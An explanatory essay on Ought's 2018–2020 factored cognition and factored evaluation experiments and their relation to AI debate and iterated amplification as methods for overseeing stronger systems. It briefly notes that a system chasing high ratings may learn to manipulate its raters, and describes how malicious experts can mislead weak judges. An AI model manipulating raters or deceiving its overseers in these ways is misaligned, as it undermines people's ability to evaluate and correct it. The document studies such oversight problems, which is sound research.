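# Ought's factored evaluation experiments and how far they can be compared with human debate trials

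## Factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate: the basic ideas

Factored cognition is a way of solving a hard cognitive task by splitting it into small pieces and giving each piece to someone who does not see the whole. In debate, two experts argue for competing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Researchers at OpenAI and at Ought, a non-profit research group, developed both ideas around 2018 as ways to train AI systems on work that no human could check directly. AI systems could not yet reason or argue well in ordinary language, so much of the early testing used people.

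### Rewarding work that one cannot check

Advice on a career or a climate policy is harder to judge than a roof repair, because the client may wait years for the outcome and even then may not know whether the advice was good. In the meantime, the client can only reward what sounds convincing. Ought's 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* framed this as the question of whether incentives can make untrusted experts as helpful as experts who want to help, even when the client cannot tell good work from bad.

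Machine learning has the same difficulty, because a system learns from whatever signal its trainers can supply. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by where that signal could come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or say whether a car drove well. They called designing a city's transit system "beyond human scale", since no single person can do it or take in enough of it to judge somebody else's attempt. Waiting a decade to see how each design turns out would be far too slow. Trainers could instead reward something easy to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a system that pursues high ratings hard enough may learn to manipulate the people who give them.

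### Factored cognition and iterated amplification

Suppose a parent wants to know whether a 300-page novel suits a twelve-year-old, and nobody has time to read it all. Thirty people read ten pages each and note anything violent or frightening. Another person, who has read none of the book, uses their notes to answer the parent. If a note is unclear (a man threatens his brother, perhaps as a joke), that person can send out a further question, and whoever receives it may split it again. The questions form a tree, with the parent's at the root.

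This is a small example of factored cognition. In its July 2018 update, Ought described the people who handle the pieces as agents "who don't know the big picture". The example also suggests how the method might fail. A novel can become oppressive through a slow build-up of mood, even if no ten pages contain anything a reader would write down.

Few people would choose so clumsy a procedure for its own sake. Much of its appeal came from iterated amplification, the training scheme that Christiano and his co-authors proposed. It starts with a person, H, and a question-answering model, X. Given a question Q, H asks a subquestion that would help, and a copy of X answers it. H asks another, and after a fixed number of these exchanges H writes an answer A to the original question. The trainers then train X to predict A from Q alone. (In practice a second model learns to imitate H's part, which saves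 human time.)

At the start X answers at random, so H can deal only with questions that a person can answer unaided. X learns to copy those answers. H can then give simple pieces to X and manage slightly harder questions, and X learns from these in turn. At every stage H with several copies of X is modestly better than X alone, and X is trained to match this team, which improves as X does. If all goes well, Christiano and colleagues expect X to approximate an exponentially large team of copies of H. For example, if everyone in a tree asks three subquestions, the tenth level below the root holds 3¹⁰, or 59,049, questions. Nobody has to run that tree, because each round of training teaches X to do the work of roughly one more level.

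All of this depends on the work being divisible. If H and ten copies of X do no better than one copy, X has nothing to learn from them and progress stops. Christiano and colleagues call this the key assumption and defend it by comparing the copies to human organisations, which often outperform individuals. In their transit example, separate copies estimate costs, check how well a design serves different groups and look for risks, while the human decides how to weigh the findings. They add that the requirement is weaker than it looks, because the copies can work one after another, they have no rival interests, and an improvement of 10% would be enough to learn from. These are good replies to the worry that dividing work is inefficient, but weaker replies to the worry that some understanding is lost when the work is divided, as with the mood of the novel.

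Christiano and colleagues trained models on five toy tasks with obvious decompositions. One was to apply a fixed reshuffling σ of up to 64 items many times, which can be split into two halves: σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)). A hand-written program did the splitting in place of H. The models learned the tasks almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, which is encouraging for the training method. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that these experiments gave no evidence about whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks, and Ought set out to gather that evidence.

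### Producing answers and judging them

A group can use factored cognition to produce answers (factored generation) or to judge answers that experts have already produced (factored evaluation). Ought illustrated the difference with a trivial task in its October 2019 update. In factored generation, a participant might be asked "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" and have to return a list. In factored evaluation, the participant sees two candidate answers to the same question and picks the better one.

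Answering a question and evaluating answers can each be split among several people. For example, two experts might be asked to list the nouns in "The dog chased the cat past the bakery". One offers *dog, cat, bakery* and the other offers *dog, chased, cat*. A judge who isn't allowed to read the sentence could ask one person whether "chased" is a noun here and another whether the second list leaves anything out. The group can then evaluate the lists without anyone in it having to compile one.

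Ought moved from factored generation to factored evaluation in March 2019, partly because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Evaluation also fits the original problem more closely, because a client with two experts needs a verdict to decide how to reward them, and a training procedure needs a score. Factored generation supplies only an example of good work, so the trainers must still decide how far other work falls short of it.

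### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes reaching a verdict through a zero-sum contest between two agents. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, then a human judge reads the exchange and decides who won.

Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport, because Alice has an incentive to bring it up. The judge also doesn't need a list of all the points for and against each destination, because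 a debate follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments, and strong opponents should choose the path that matters. Alice may not switch to Hawaii during the debate, because that would concede that Bob had an adequate reply to Alaska.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and his co-authors supported it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. In the analogy, a fast algorithm replaces the human judge. If a single agent presents an answer with its evidence, the algorithm can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If two perfect opponents take turns, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is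 much larger than NP.

Counting prime numbers shows how the judge gains this power. Alice states how many primes lie below 2ⁿ and how many lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about n rounds they are disputing a single number, which the judge tests. The judge has in effect checked a count over 2ⁿ numbers by doing some subtraction and one primality test.

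Irving and colleagues treated how much of this carries over to people as an open empirical question. Human judges may hold on to their existing beliefs. They may have to weigh many pieces of weak evidence together, whereas debate tends to focus on one. Some arguments depend on concepts that the judge cannot understand.

Debate and amplification are closely related, and Irving and colleagues say they arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification better. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, whereas in debate the answers come from someone defending a position. Factored evaluation, as Ought came to practise it, borrows from both. It has debate's opposed experts but divides the judge's work among several people. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) names this stepwise judging as the main difference from debate, where the judge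 usually looks at the entire exchange. However, Irving and colleagues had already imagined a debate of 100 statements before a judge who could follow only three at a time. They thought such a judge would lose little in theory but might make more mistakes in practice.

### People in place of AI systems

A direct test of either method would need an AI system more capable than its human judge, and in 2018 such systems existed only for narrow tasks. Irving and colleagues suggested replacing "thinks better" with "knows more" by giving the experts information that the judge cannot see and limiting how much of it they can pass on.

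Irving and colleagues first tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. Two debating programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing single pixels to a judging program. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar chose the six pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. They also built a website where human debaters argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. They tested it only informally, and found that lying was extremely difficult once the players knew the game.

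Human experts can argue in ordinary language, which no program could do well at the time. Because people tend to be truthful, experimenters assign an honest expert to argue for the correct answer and a malicious expert to argue for a wrong one. If the honest expert can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to win should end up honest. Ought also ran its experiments with people because machine learning was not ready for open-ended reasoning, and it planned to automate the participants' work step by step.

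One drawback of the substitution is that a judge who has not read a text lacks information, which one well-chosen quotation may supply, while a judge who does not understand physics lacks a skill that quotations alone will not provide. Success with the first kind of judge is therefore limited evidence about the second, which is closer to the situation that worried these researchers. The malicious experts are probably also too weak, because someone who plays the part for a few hours a week will have explored far fewer deceptions than a system trained on millions of debates.

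### Ought from 2018 to 2023

In July 2018 Ought had two prototype programs for splitting questions, and had tried decomposition only informally with single users. Later that year it ran its first group experiments, on reading-comprehension questions and programming puzzles. Ought (2018) called them exploratory and did not offer them as substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. In 2019 Ought ran trials in which honest and malicious experts faced judges who could read only a few hundred characters. The January 2020 report covered a simpler design, in which participants judged single steps of short arguments about film reviews.

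After that, Ought turned towards software. *Updates*, its list of posts, contains no later report of factored evaluation with human participants. It records work on forecasting and then on Elicit, a research assistant that finds academic papers, answers questions about them and summarises their findings.

Ought continued to use the older idea in that product. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) described how Ought's developers built programs out of many small calls to a language model, then repeatedly found the step that failed and repaired it. They called this general approach process supervision, meaning that people check the steps of the reasoning as well as the final answer. In September of that year, Ought (2023) announced that Elicit had become an independent public benefit corporation with $9 million in funding. Most of the staff had moved there, and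 Ought's board expected its own operations to be minimal for the next few years.

Ought's experiments and the debate trials address the same problem, but it is unclear how far, if at all, their results can be compared. The experimenters gave their judges different amounts to read, used very different amounts of labour for each decision and measured success in different ways. It is also unclear how to test fairly which method brings a weak judge closer to the truth.

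## Dividing a problem among many people: the Mosaic and Relay experiments of 2018

Ought's first group experiments, in 2018, attempted factored generation, and no participant was trying to mislead the others. Ought used two programs, Mosaic and Relay. Mosaic arranges the work as a tree of questions, and Relay passes one problem along a line of programmers.

### How Mosaic works

A Mosaic workspace is a page that holds one question. The participant who receives it can answer the question or write subquestions, each of which opens a workspace for somebody else. Suppose the question is why the narrator of a story has kept her brother's letters. The first participant asks what the letters say and how the narrator feels about her brother. Two other people receive those questions, and one of them may ask a narrower one. Once both answers are in, a participant, not necessarily the first, receives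 the original workspace and uses them to write the final answer.

Participants access the story through pointers, which are links that each stand for a piece of text. They can open a pointer to read the text or put it unopened into a subquestion. This lets them ask what a passage says about the letters without having read it.

The first version of Mosaic, built by Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber, could not assign questions to different users. In July, Ought (2018) planned to have a human manager assign them to about five participants. It hoped this would be an easy way to get evidence on how much harder decomposition becomes when participants are isolated from one another. Its informal trials with single users could not show this, because a person who breaks up a question alone still remembers all of it while answering each part.

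Managing the work by hand was harder than expected, Ought reported at the end of the year, so the web developer Zak Miller added an automatic scheduler. It kept two people from working in the same workspace, spread the effort evenly across the top-level questions, and held each question back until its subquestions had answers.

Without further rules, a sensible participant would read the whole passage and answer the question. Miller built two kinds of limit to prevent this. A time budget gives each workspace a number of minutes, which a participant can use or pass on. With ten minutes for a question, she might use two herself, give three to each of two subquestions, and leave two for whoever combines the answers. The alternative is a context limit, which caps the number of characters that can enter and leave a workspace.

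### Seven sessions on reading questions

Over two months in late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions online. Each had 7 to 10 participants, who came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that studies risks from AI) and similar organisations. Together they spent about 50 hours, including time discussing strategy and software problems. In all but one session they worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. All but the last session had time limits, generally 90 seconds per workspace.

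The groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought estimated that a question which takes one person 5 to 10 minutes takes at least one to two hours when a group factors it. The sessions were too short for that. In the second session, participants worked on five questions, so even if ten people had worked for the whole hour without stopping to talk, each question would have received only two hours of labour. The short sessions therefore largely explain why so few questions were finished. Ought thought its participants could have solved many or all of the questions with more time, which is plausible, but it had not yet run the longer sessions that would have tested this.

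Mosaic is slower than working alone because a lone reader goes through the passage once and remembers it for every later step. In Mosaic, each new participant has to understand the question, decide which pointers to open, and write an answer that makes sense to someone who has seen none of this. If the answer is vague, the next person has to ask again, which takes more time.

Participants also lacked settled habits for working together. For example, they did not agree on whether to use all the time in a budget or return what was left. Ought first asked people to limit themselves in various ways, such as not opening too many pointers, but later let them do anything the software allowed, which made the rules simpler to follow. It also came to want a mostly stable team whose members could get better at decomposition over several weeks.

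### Limiting text rather than time

The 90-second limit made people divide the work, but it also made them frantic, and Ought suspected that this made the problems harder than they needed to be. A participant who wrote a muddled subquestion because she was running out of time might have divided the problem well with another minute, so her failure doesn't show that the question is hard to decompose.

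By the end of the year Ought was more optimistic about limiting text, for example to 400 characters of input and output per workspace. That is roughly 70 words, so nobody can read a whole SAT passage, however long they spend. A text limit also treats people more equally than a 90-second time limit, which lets only fast readers get through much of a passage.

A text limit, unlike a time limit, doesn't cap the labour that goes into each piece, since someone could think about 70 words for an hour. An experimenter who limits only text learns whether people can manage without seeing the whole problem, but has to record working time separately to learn how much labour this takes. Ought nevertheless kept to text limits in 2019, when it added malicious experts.

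### Oracles

If even a short reading question needs hours of work, harder questions will need far more time than volunteers can give. Ought therefore added oracles, participants with full background information and an unlimited budget. An oracle answers the subquestions from which the experimenters would learn least and leaves the rest to people working under the usual limits.

For the earlier question about the letters, one branch of the tree might be to find the year the brother left home. A group could clearly find that date by searching the passage a few lines at a time, so an oracle can read the passage and supply it. Another branch might be to decide whether the narrator has forgiven him. The evidence for that may lie in her tone throughout the story, so this branch is worth testing with isolated participants.

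An experiment with oracles can reach more interesting questions in the same number of hours, but its result depends on whether the experimenters guessed correctly which branches were easy. If an oracle answers a subquestion that an isolated group would have got wrong, the whole tree looks more successful than it would have been without the oracle. To work out how much work the full tree would take, the experimenters also need to count, or at least estimate, the oracle's labour.

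Ought concluded cautiously that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that its participants could learn to solve SAT reading questions reliably, but only after much practice on that one type of question. It also thought the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem. In the long run, participants would need to break problems down much more finely, into something closer to algorithms for reasoning with concepts, and it is hard to see how success at the SAT would show that they could.

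### Relay

Ought designed Mosaic on the assumption that a tree of questions is a good way to organise the work. It dropped that assumption in Relay to see how people would organise the work themselves.

The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the amplification paper. Blogging as bshlgrs (2017), he described a game in which a player receives a hard programming problem by email, works on it for at most ten minutes, and then writes the email for the next player. This continues with new players until someone solves the problem. He suggested keeping a list of tasks at the top of the email. The first player might spot three possible approaches and ask later players to investigate one each. Someone would then read their summaries and choose an approach.

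His example was to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes, itself included. He expected to make little progress in ten minutes but was 75% confident that he could solve it in five hours. He wanted to know how much longer the work would take if it were split into ten-minute pieces, and how this would change with the length of the pieces. Ten-second pieces seemed impossible to him, and two-week pieces fairly easy. He also expected the answer to depend on the task. He thought building a web application's front end might take less than twice as long this way, because the steps come in an obvious order. But he doubted that any number of copies of himself, each working for ten minutes, could translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French.

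Ben Goldhaber built the Relay software for Ought and ran the experiment between September and November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website that offers mathematical puzzles to solve by writing code and checks the answers automatically. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and an editor for code, then left both to the next player. The organisers thought one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

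By Ought's count at the end of 2018, 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, for a total of about 47 hours. At least five attempts went into 25 of the problems, and the players solved four. (The organisers later put the totals at 103 people and 48 hours; the figures used here are the earlier ones.)

Most of the 40 problems received little work, which may help explain why only four were solved. Each got seven turns on average, or 70 minutes, which is within the range a single programmer might have needed. The 15 problems with fewer than five turns got 40 minutes at most. Even if Relay was only slightly less efficient than one person working alone, it could have left many of these unsolved.

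The individual chains are more informative. On a problem called Prize Strings, three players built quickly on one another's work and reached the right answer. On another, A Scoop of Blancmange, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by about 0.00000001, which Project Euler still counts as wrong. The longest chain had 41 players, who between them could have spent almost seven hours on Pandigital Step Numbers. The task was to count the numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. The players' program kept track of which digits a number had used so far, but one line marked the first digit as unused. The mistake was still there when the last player finished, and it is probably why they didn't solve the problem.

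A single programmer might have made the same mistake, but she would have known how the rest of the program worked and could have spent an afternoon looking for the cause of the wrong answer. A Relay player had ten minutes to understand the problem, read the code and find the faulty line. Each player could also assume that an earlier one had checked the code. Ought noted that it is difficult to be sure that strangers have not introduced bugs, and recommended writing a test for each subproblem so that later players would not have to take the code on trust.

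Notes also slowed players down, since some documents grew to ten pages and could take a whole turn to read. Players made the most progress when somebody had left a clear, self-contained next step. On one problem about prime numbers, that step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime. A player could do this in ten minutes without understanding what the test was for, which is how factored cognition is meant to work. Over time, players learned to spend part of a turn preparing the next one, by restating the problem more simply or marking which parts of the notes to ignore.

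### Whether the failures count against factored cognition

Some AI safety researchers think Relay's results were predictable from experience of ordinary workplaces. In their view, people who design something complicated together have to keep explaining things to one another until they all understand much of the whole, because the best solution to a problem in one part often lies in another. If a motor overheats, for example, the best fix may be to change the software that drives it, and only someone who knows about both will think of that.

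They accept that some work divides well, as on an assembly line. But supervising AI by decomposition requires that nearly every important problem can be divided, including all the subproblems that arise. One crucial subproblem that people cannot split without losing something important could spoil the final answer. This is a serious objection to the general programme. The 2018 experiments do not answer it, and it is less clear how much they strengthen it.

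Relay in particular is weak evidence, because a failure has so many possible causes. Some players would not have solved the problems on their own. Most were new to the game, and it took several attempts to learn that leaving the next person in a good position matters more than getting as far as possible. Ought also made no rigorous comparison with the same people working alone. Even the successes are hard to interpret, since every player could read the original problem, and a strong programmer might ignore the notes and solve it in one turn. (According to a second-hand account, this did happen.)

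Ought had not claimed to be testing the theory of factored cognition. Andreas Stuhlmüller, its chief executive, explained in a forum comment that the purpose so far had been to get good feedback on the set-up. He thought scaling up any of the early versions would have been a mistake, since it is easy to keep people busy without learning anything about the question of interest. The experiments therefore neither support factored cognition nor refute it.

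Defenders also argue that the theory concerns much larger groups. Ought's *Factored Cognition* asks the reader to imagine having 15 minutes to answer a question with the help of 100 equally capable assistants, who each have 15 minutes and 100 assistants of their own. That already makes 10,101 people and about 2,500 hours of work. No group of volunteers could imitate this, but Ought hoped that software could fill in much of such a tree by reusing people's earlier work. In one demonstration with Ought's program Affable, a person worked through two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. The program could then evaluate every later expression by repeating the recorded steps. The result is impressive, but interpreting a story, unlike evaluating these expressions, does not follow a few exact rules.

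Real organisations often find coordination harder as they grow, so there is no obvious reason to expect a large tree to succeed where small ones fail. But the defenders have some grounds for thinking that AI systems would coordinate better than people. Copies of one model would share the same interests and be equally skilled, and developers could work out a good procedure once and give it to all of them. Relay's players had to invent theirs as they went along.

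The standard of comparison is also a problem. Iterated amplification only needs a group to do modestly better than one person who has the same short time as each member, so the group may be far less efficient than one person with plenty of time. For Mosaic, the relevant comparison would be between a group whose members have 90 seconds each and one person who has 90 seconds in total. Someone who must read a passage and answer a question about it in that time will often have to guess. If a group reliably got the answer right after two hours, that would be inefficient but good evidence for the key assumption behind amplification. A small experiment could test this, but neither Mosaic nor Relay included the comparison.

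Ought's chief operating officer, who posts as jungofthewon, disliked arguments from workplace anecdotes, which she thought could become an "endless and uninteresting game" of trading examples. She cared more about how researchers should update on one another's results, and asked what preregistration might look like in the field. Preregistration means writing down before an experiment what will be measured and how it will be analysed. If Ought and its critics had agreed beforehand on how many problems Relay players should solve in a given number of hours, and on how the same players would do alone, the result of four solutions out of 40 might have helped settle their disagreement.

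## Recursive questioning of honest and malicious experts: the 2019 game

In March 2019 Ought changed the groups' task from producing answers to choosing between the answers of two experts, one of whom was lying.

### Why Ought changed direction

Ought gave four reasons for the switch. One was that decomposition is a roundabout way to get an answer that an expert can already supply. If a doctor, or a machine-learning system that has learned a whole task at once, can give a good answer, the client may as well take it and put the effort into checking it. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku.

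Ought had also found that factored generation needed extremely large trees for any task complex enough to be interesting. Oracles could shrink the trees, but somebody had to decide which branches to leave to isolated participants. Ought considered giving that choice to adversaries, who would win by finding a case where decomposition failed. Such an experiment is close to factored evaluation.

The remaining reason concerned training. Suppose a group works out that a critic "admires the record but finds it too long", and a model learning to imitate the group produces "likes most of it" and then "finds it too long". Neither matches the group's answer, so the trainers need a way to tell which is better. Counting shared words would favour "finds it too long", although "likes most of it" is arguably closer to the critic's view. In factored evaluation, the group compares the two answers directly.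 In its talk on delegation, Ought described this as effectively the same thing as amplification with reinforcement learning. The model proposes its own answers instead of copying the group's, and the group's choice between them serves as the reward.

### The rules

In the version Ought described in October 2019, the root question was what a reviewer for Pitchfork, an online music magazine, thought of an album. One honest and one malicious expert read the whole review, and each gave an answer. The judge did not know which expert was which and could read at most 650 characters, or roughly 110 words, too little to cover the review.

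Before deciding, the judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts could reply to each question, and a different judge decided which reply was honest. That judge saw only the new question and the two replies, and could also ask questions, which went to other judges. A branch of questioning ended when a judge chose between two replies without asking anything.

The experts could make false claims about the review, but nobody could invent a quote or lie about where it appeared in the text. Without this rule, a judge in each new contest would have only one expert's word against the other's. Because of the rule, the questions could eventually lead to a passage short enough for a judge to read and compare with the experts' claims.

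Ought paid contractors to play the three roles. It reported that by October more than 60 people were spending a combined 150-plus hours a week on the experiments, about three times the total for all seven Mosaic sessions in 2018. The album reviews were a starting point, and the talk also mentioned tests with Wikipedia and magazine articles. Ought hoped to move on to experts who had read whole books or could search the web, and eventually to specialists whose concepts a judge could not learn in a reasonable time.

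### An invented example

In an invented example, a critic has reviewed a folk band's second album. The honest expert says the critic admires it but thinks it is too long. The malicious expert says the critic is disappointed and misses the band's early work. Ana, the first judge, finds both answers plausible, so she asks whether the critic prefers the new album to the band's first.

A second judge, Ben, receives Ana's question but knows nothing about the original question. The honest expert replies that the critic prefers the new album, and quotes her description of the first album as "a rough sketch" for the new one. The malicious expert replies that she prefers the first album, and quotes her remark that it had "a charm they will never recover". Both quotes are genuine. Ben asks what the critic writes immediately after the remark about charm.

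Chloe, the third judge, receives that question. The honest expert quotes the next sentence, "Thank goodness, because charm was all they had." The malicious expert claims the critic then mourns the loss, and quotes a line about an old song she misses. That line is real, but it comes three paragraphs later. Chloe can see where both quotes appear, so she picks the honest reply without asking anything.

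Ben now knows that the remark was a joke mocking the first album, and he picks the honest reply to Ana's question. Ana learns that the critic prefers the new album. She can choose the honest answer to the root question immediately, or use some of her five remaining questions to make sure.

Together the three judges have caught a quote taken out of context, though none has read the review. They could because the deception depended on a single sentence rather than the tone of the whole review.

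### What Ought could and could not show

Ought wanted to show that judges would consistently choose the honest answer, even against a malicious expert who was very strong or had many advantages. In October 2019 it said that it had not yet shown this for reading comprehension. Its update contains no overall accuracy figure, so readers cannot tell how far short the judges fell. They could have been right 55% of the time, which is barely better than guessing between two answers and would make the questioning nearly useless, or 85% of the time, which would have been a promising start.

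Part of the trouble was that judges did not know what to ask. Ought had expected good strategies to emerge if it set the rules, gave people feedback and let them try to win. Some interesting tactics appeared, but many were too specific to the game. A judge might learn, for example, to ask for the last sentence of every review, because critics often give their verdict there. That could win many contests about albums, but it would be little use for comparing two answers about eye surgery.

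Ought concluded that a few people needed to work on strategies for long stretches, and that a background in probability and logic helped. This makes the early results harder to interpret. A judge may have chosen the wrong answer because such a question can't be judged in pieces, or just because nobody had yet found the right way to divide it.

### Four strategies for questioning

Ought listed four of the strategies it had seen. In Claim Validation, by Erol Can Akbaba, the judge splits each expert's answer into separate claims. The experts then provide evidence for each claim and argue about whose evidence is better. In the invented example, the judge would check separately whether the critic admires the album and whether she finds it too long. This would make it harder for an expert to hide a false claim among true ones. But an answer can also mislead by leaving something out, and checking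 the claims it contains may not reveal the omission.

Liam Donovan's Malicious Credences asks the experts how likely each answer is to be the better one, which parts of each answer are likely to mislead, and what evidence would most help the judge. The malicious expert can lie about the probabilities, but the replies may still help by showing the judge where the experts disagree and which quotes they most want to discuss.

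Paul Christiano and Ought's William Saunders suggested that the judge always ask the experts what procedure to use to decide between the two answers, and then follow it. This is attractive when the judge knows too little about a subject to think of a useful question. However, the two experts will probably recommend different procedures, and another judge then has to decide which one is sound, which may or may not be easier than answering the original question.

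Saunders proposed Factored Justification, in which the experts start by writing a complete argument for each answer in a standard format with several levels. Mati Roy had a version called Factored Explanation. The judges then check the two arguments, so they no longer have to invent questions as they go and can see from the beginning roughly how much there is to check. Ought used written arguments of this general kind in its next experiment, on film reviews.

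Ought thought none of the four was sufficient on its own, but that all of them contained the seeds of something better.

### Mistakes and voting

Even a skilled judge with a good strategy will sometimes misread a question or select the wrong reply by accident. One such mistake at the bottom of the tree can decide the root question, even if everyone above it reasons well. In the invented example, if Chloe had misunderstood Ben's question and picked the malicious reply, Ben would probably have concluded that the critic preferred the first album, which would have given Ana a good reason to choose the wrong answer.

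Suppose each of the three judges is right nine times out of ten, and the malicious expert wins if any of them makes a mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the honest expert wins 0.9³, or about 73%, of the time. A malicious expert could therefore do fairly well by relying on the judges' mistakes, winning about 27% of the time.

Ought's remedy was ensembling, which here means having several people judge the same piece of work and vote. If three people vote on each decision and each is right 90% of the time, the majority is right about 97% of the time. The honest expert then wins about 92% of the contests, but Ought has to pay nine judges instead of three.

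Voting works well against occasional carelessness, but it helps much less when the malicious expert has found a quote that misleads nearly everyone, because the voters will then tend to make the same mistake. In October 2019 Ought was still looking into ensembling "as a first step", and it reported no measurement of how much the votes had reduced errors.

### The tree that did not finish

Ought had left factored generation partly because the trees grew too large, but they also grew too large in factored evaluation. In one case, which Ought called extreme, 22 participants worked on 195 assignments and the judges asked 42 subquestions. After more than two months, nobody had chosen an answer to the root question.

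Participants took turns and could work at any time of day, so much of the two months may have been spent waiting. The number of assignments is a better measure of the work. Each question needs replies from the experts and a decision from a judge, who may have to return to it several times as answers to subquestions arrive. This tree had between four and five assignments per subquestion.

An unfinished tree does not show whether the judges would have found the honest answer. Too many unfinished trees can also distort the results from the finished ones. If the finished trees are mostly about reviews with an obvious verdict, the judges will succeed more often on them than they would have on all the reviews. Ought needed complete trees to find out whether any strategy reliably led to the right answer.

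### Most Interesting Branch

Ought's solution was a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch, in which the honest and malicious experts agree to explore only one path down the tree of questions and defer to each other's answers everywhere else.

Suppose Ana had also asked what the critic thought of the singing and whether she recommended the album. Under the original rules, each of these questions could have gone to another judge, who could ask six more. Under the new rule, the experts might agree that their real disagreement is about the first album. For each of the other two questions, one expert accepts the other's reply, so no judge has to examine it. If Ben asks several questions, the experts again pick one to dispute.

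This makes the game similar to debate, which also follows a single path. Irving and colleagues had compared such a path to a game of Go, where the best opening move depends on every way the game could continue, but a single game between strong players still gives some evidence about which opening was better. Most Interesting Branch relies on the same idea. The experts know the review, so they should be able to tell which disagreement will decide the contest.

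The game still differs from debate. The judges ask the questions, whereas debaters decide for themselves what to say next, so a poor question can send both experts down an unhelpful path. Each judge also sees only a small part of the contest, so no single judge can notice when two replies from different parts of the tree contradict each other.

The rule also makes the honest expert's task harder. In a full tree she can contest every false reply, but with only one path she has to find the falsehood that matters most, and the judge above will treat any other she concedes as true. A malicious expert might exploit this by spreading many small exaggerations through the tree, none of which seems worth using the only path to contest. When the honest expert loses, the judges may have been misled, or she may have picked the wrong branch. Ought did not report how often trees finished under the new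 rule or how often the honest expert won.

Ought planned to simplify the experiments further over the following months. Its own staff would devise strategies that should work beyond reading comprehension and test them first on single-layer trees. Ought had also assembled a review board of ten academics to advise on its experiments, and was building Mosaic2, a more flexible program that could run factored generation, factored evaluation and debate. With such a program, Ought could have tried factored evaluation and debate on the same questions with the same pool of participants. But it ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, and its updates record no such trial.

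## Judging an argument one step at a time: the movie-review experiment

In the 2019 game, judges had to work out what to ask, and some trees grew too large to finish. Ought's last experiment on factored evaluation removed both difficulties by having experts write short arguments in advance and asking judges only to rate how convincing each step was. William Saunders, who had proposed such written arguments as a strategy for the game, ran the study with Ben Rachbach, Owain Evans and two other colleagues. Ought published the results in January 2020.

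### Building a claim tree

For each trial, an expert read a randomly chosen film review by the American critic Roger Ebert and wrote a root claim about it that the expert was at least 90% sure was either true or false. One claim was that the film "takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using subclaims backed by quotes from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotes to rebut the steps of the argument.

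Suppose Ebert enjoys a thriller but complains about its last ten minutes, and the expert writes the false claim that he thinks the ending ruins the film. She might argue that he finds the ending implausible and that he had lost interest in the characters by then, supporting each of these subclaims with its own quotes. This tree has three steps, one from the two subclaims to the root claim and one from each subclaim's quotes to that subclaim.

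Each judge saw only one step. Judges of the root step estimated how likely the root claim would be if all of the subclaims were true. They didn't need to decide whether Ebert really found the ending implausible, because other people were checking that subclaim against the quotes. Every judge gave a rating from 0% to 100% and explained it in a sentence or two.

Unlike the 2019 game, the experiment did not have two competing answers. If the root claim was false, its writer was in effect the malicious expert and the rebuttal writer was the honest one. If it was true, the roles were reversed. The rebuttal writer could only quote the review, not explain what was wrong with a step, and this restriction turned out to matter a great deal.

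Ought made three versions of each tree. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim, so their ratings showed whether people could guess the answer without evidence. At depth 1, judges also saw quotes for and against the claim, so one person could read the whole argument. Only the depth-2 version had subclaims and divided the argument among several judges.

### Turning ratings into a verdict

Ought combined ("ensembled") the ratings of each step into one number by taking a percentile, instead of using the votes it had considered for the game. With four ratings, the 25th percentile lies three quarters of the way from the lowest to the second lowest, so for ratings of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, it is 17.5%. A low percentile gives more influence to the most sceptical judges.

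A step counted as valid if this number was above a chosen threshold. Ought then applied a weakest-link rule, under which it classified the root claim as true only if every step in the tree was valid. The thriller tree might receive these ratings:

| Step | Four ratings (%) | Average | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subclaims to "the ending ruins the film" | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 75 | 67.5 |
| Quotes to "he finds the ending implausible" | 70, 80, 80, 90 | 80 | 77.5 |
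| Quotes to "he had lost interest in the characters" | 20, 50, 80, 90 | 60 | 42.5 |

With a threshold of 50%, the last step fails, so the method correctly rejects the root claim. If Ought had used the average instead of the 25th percentile, all three steps would have passed on the same twelve ratings, and the method would have accepted the false claim.

The weakest-link rule suits a proof, where one bad inference ruins the conclusion. It fits less well when the evidence is cumulative. If an expert gives four good reasons to think Ebert liked a film and adds a fifth that the quotes don't support, a sensible reader would probably still believe the claim, even though it fails under the rule.

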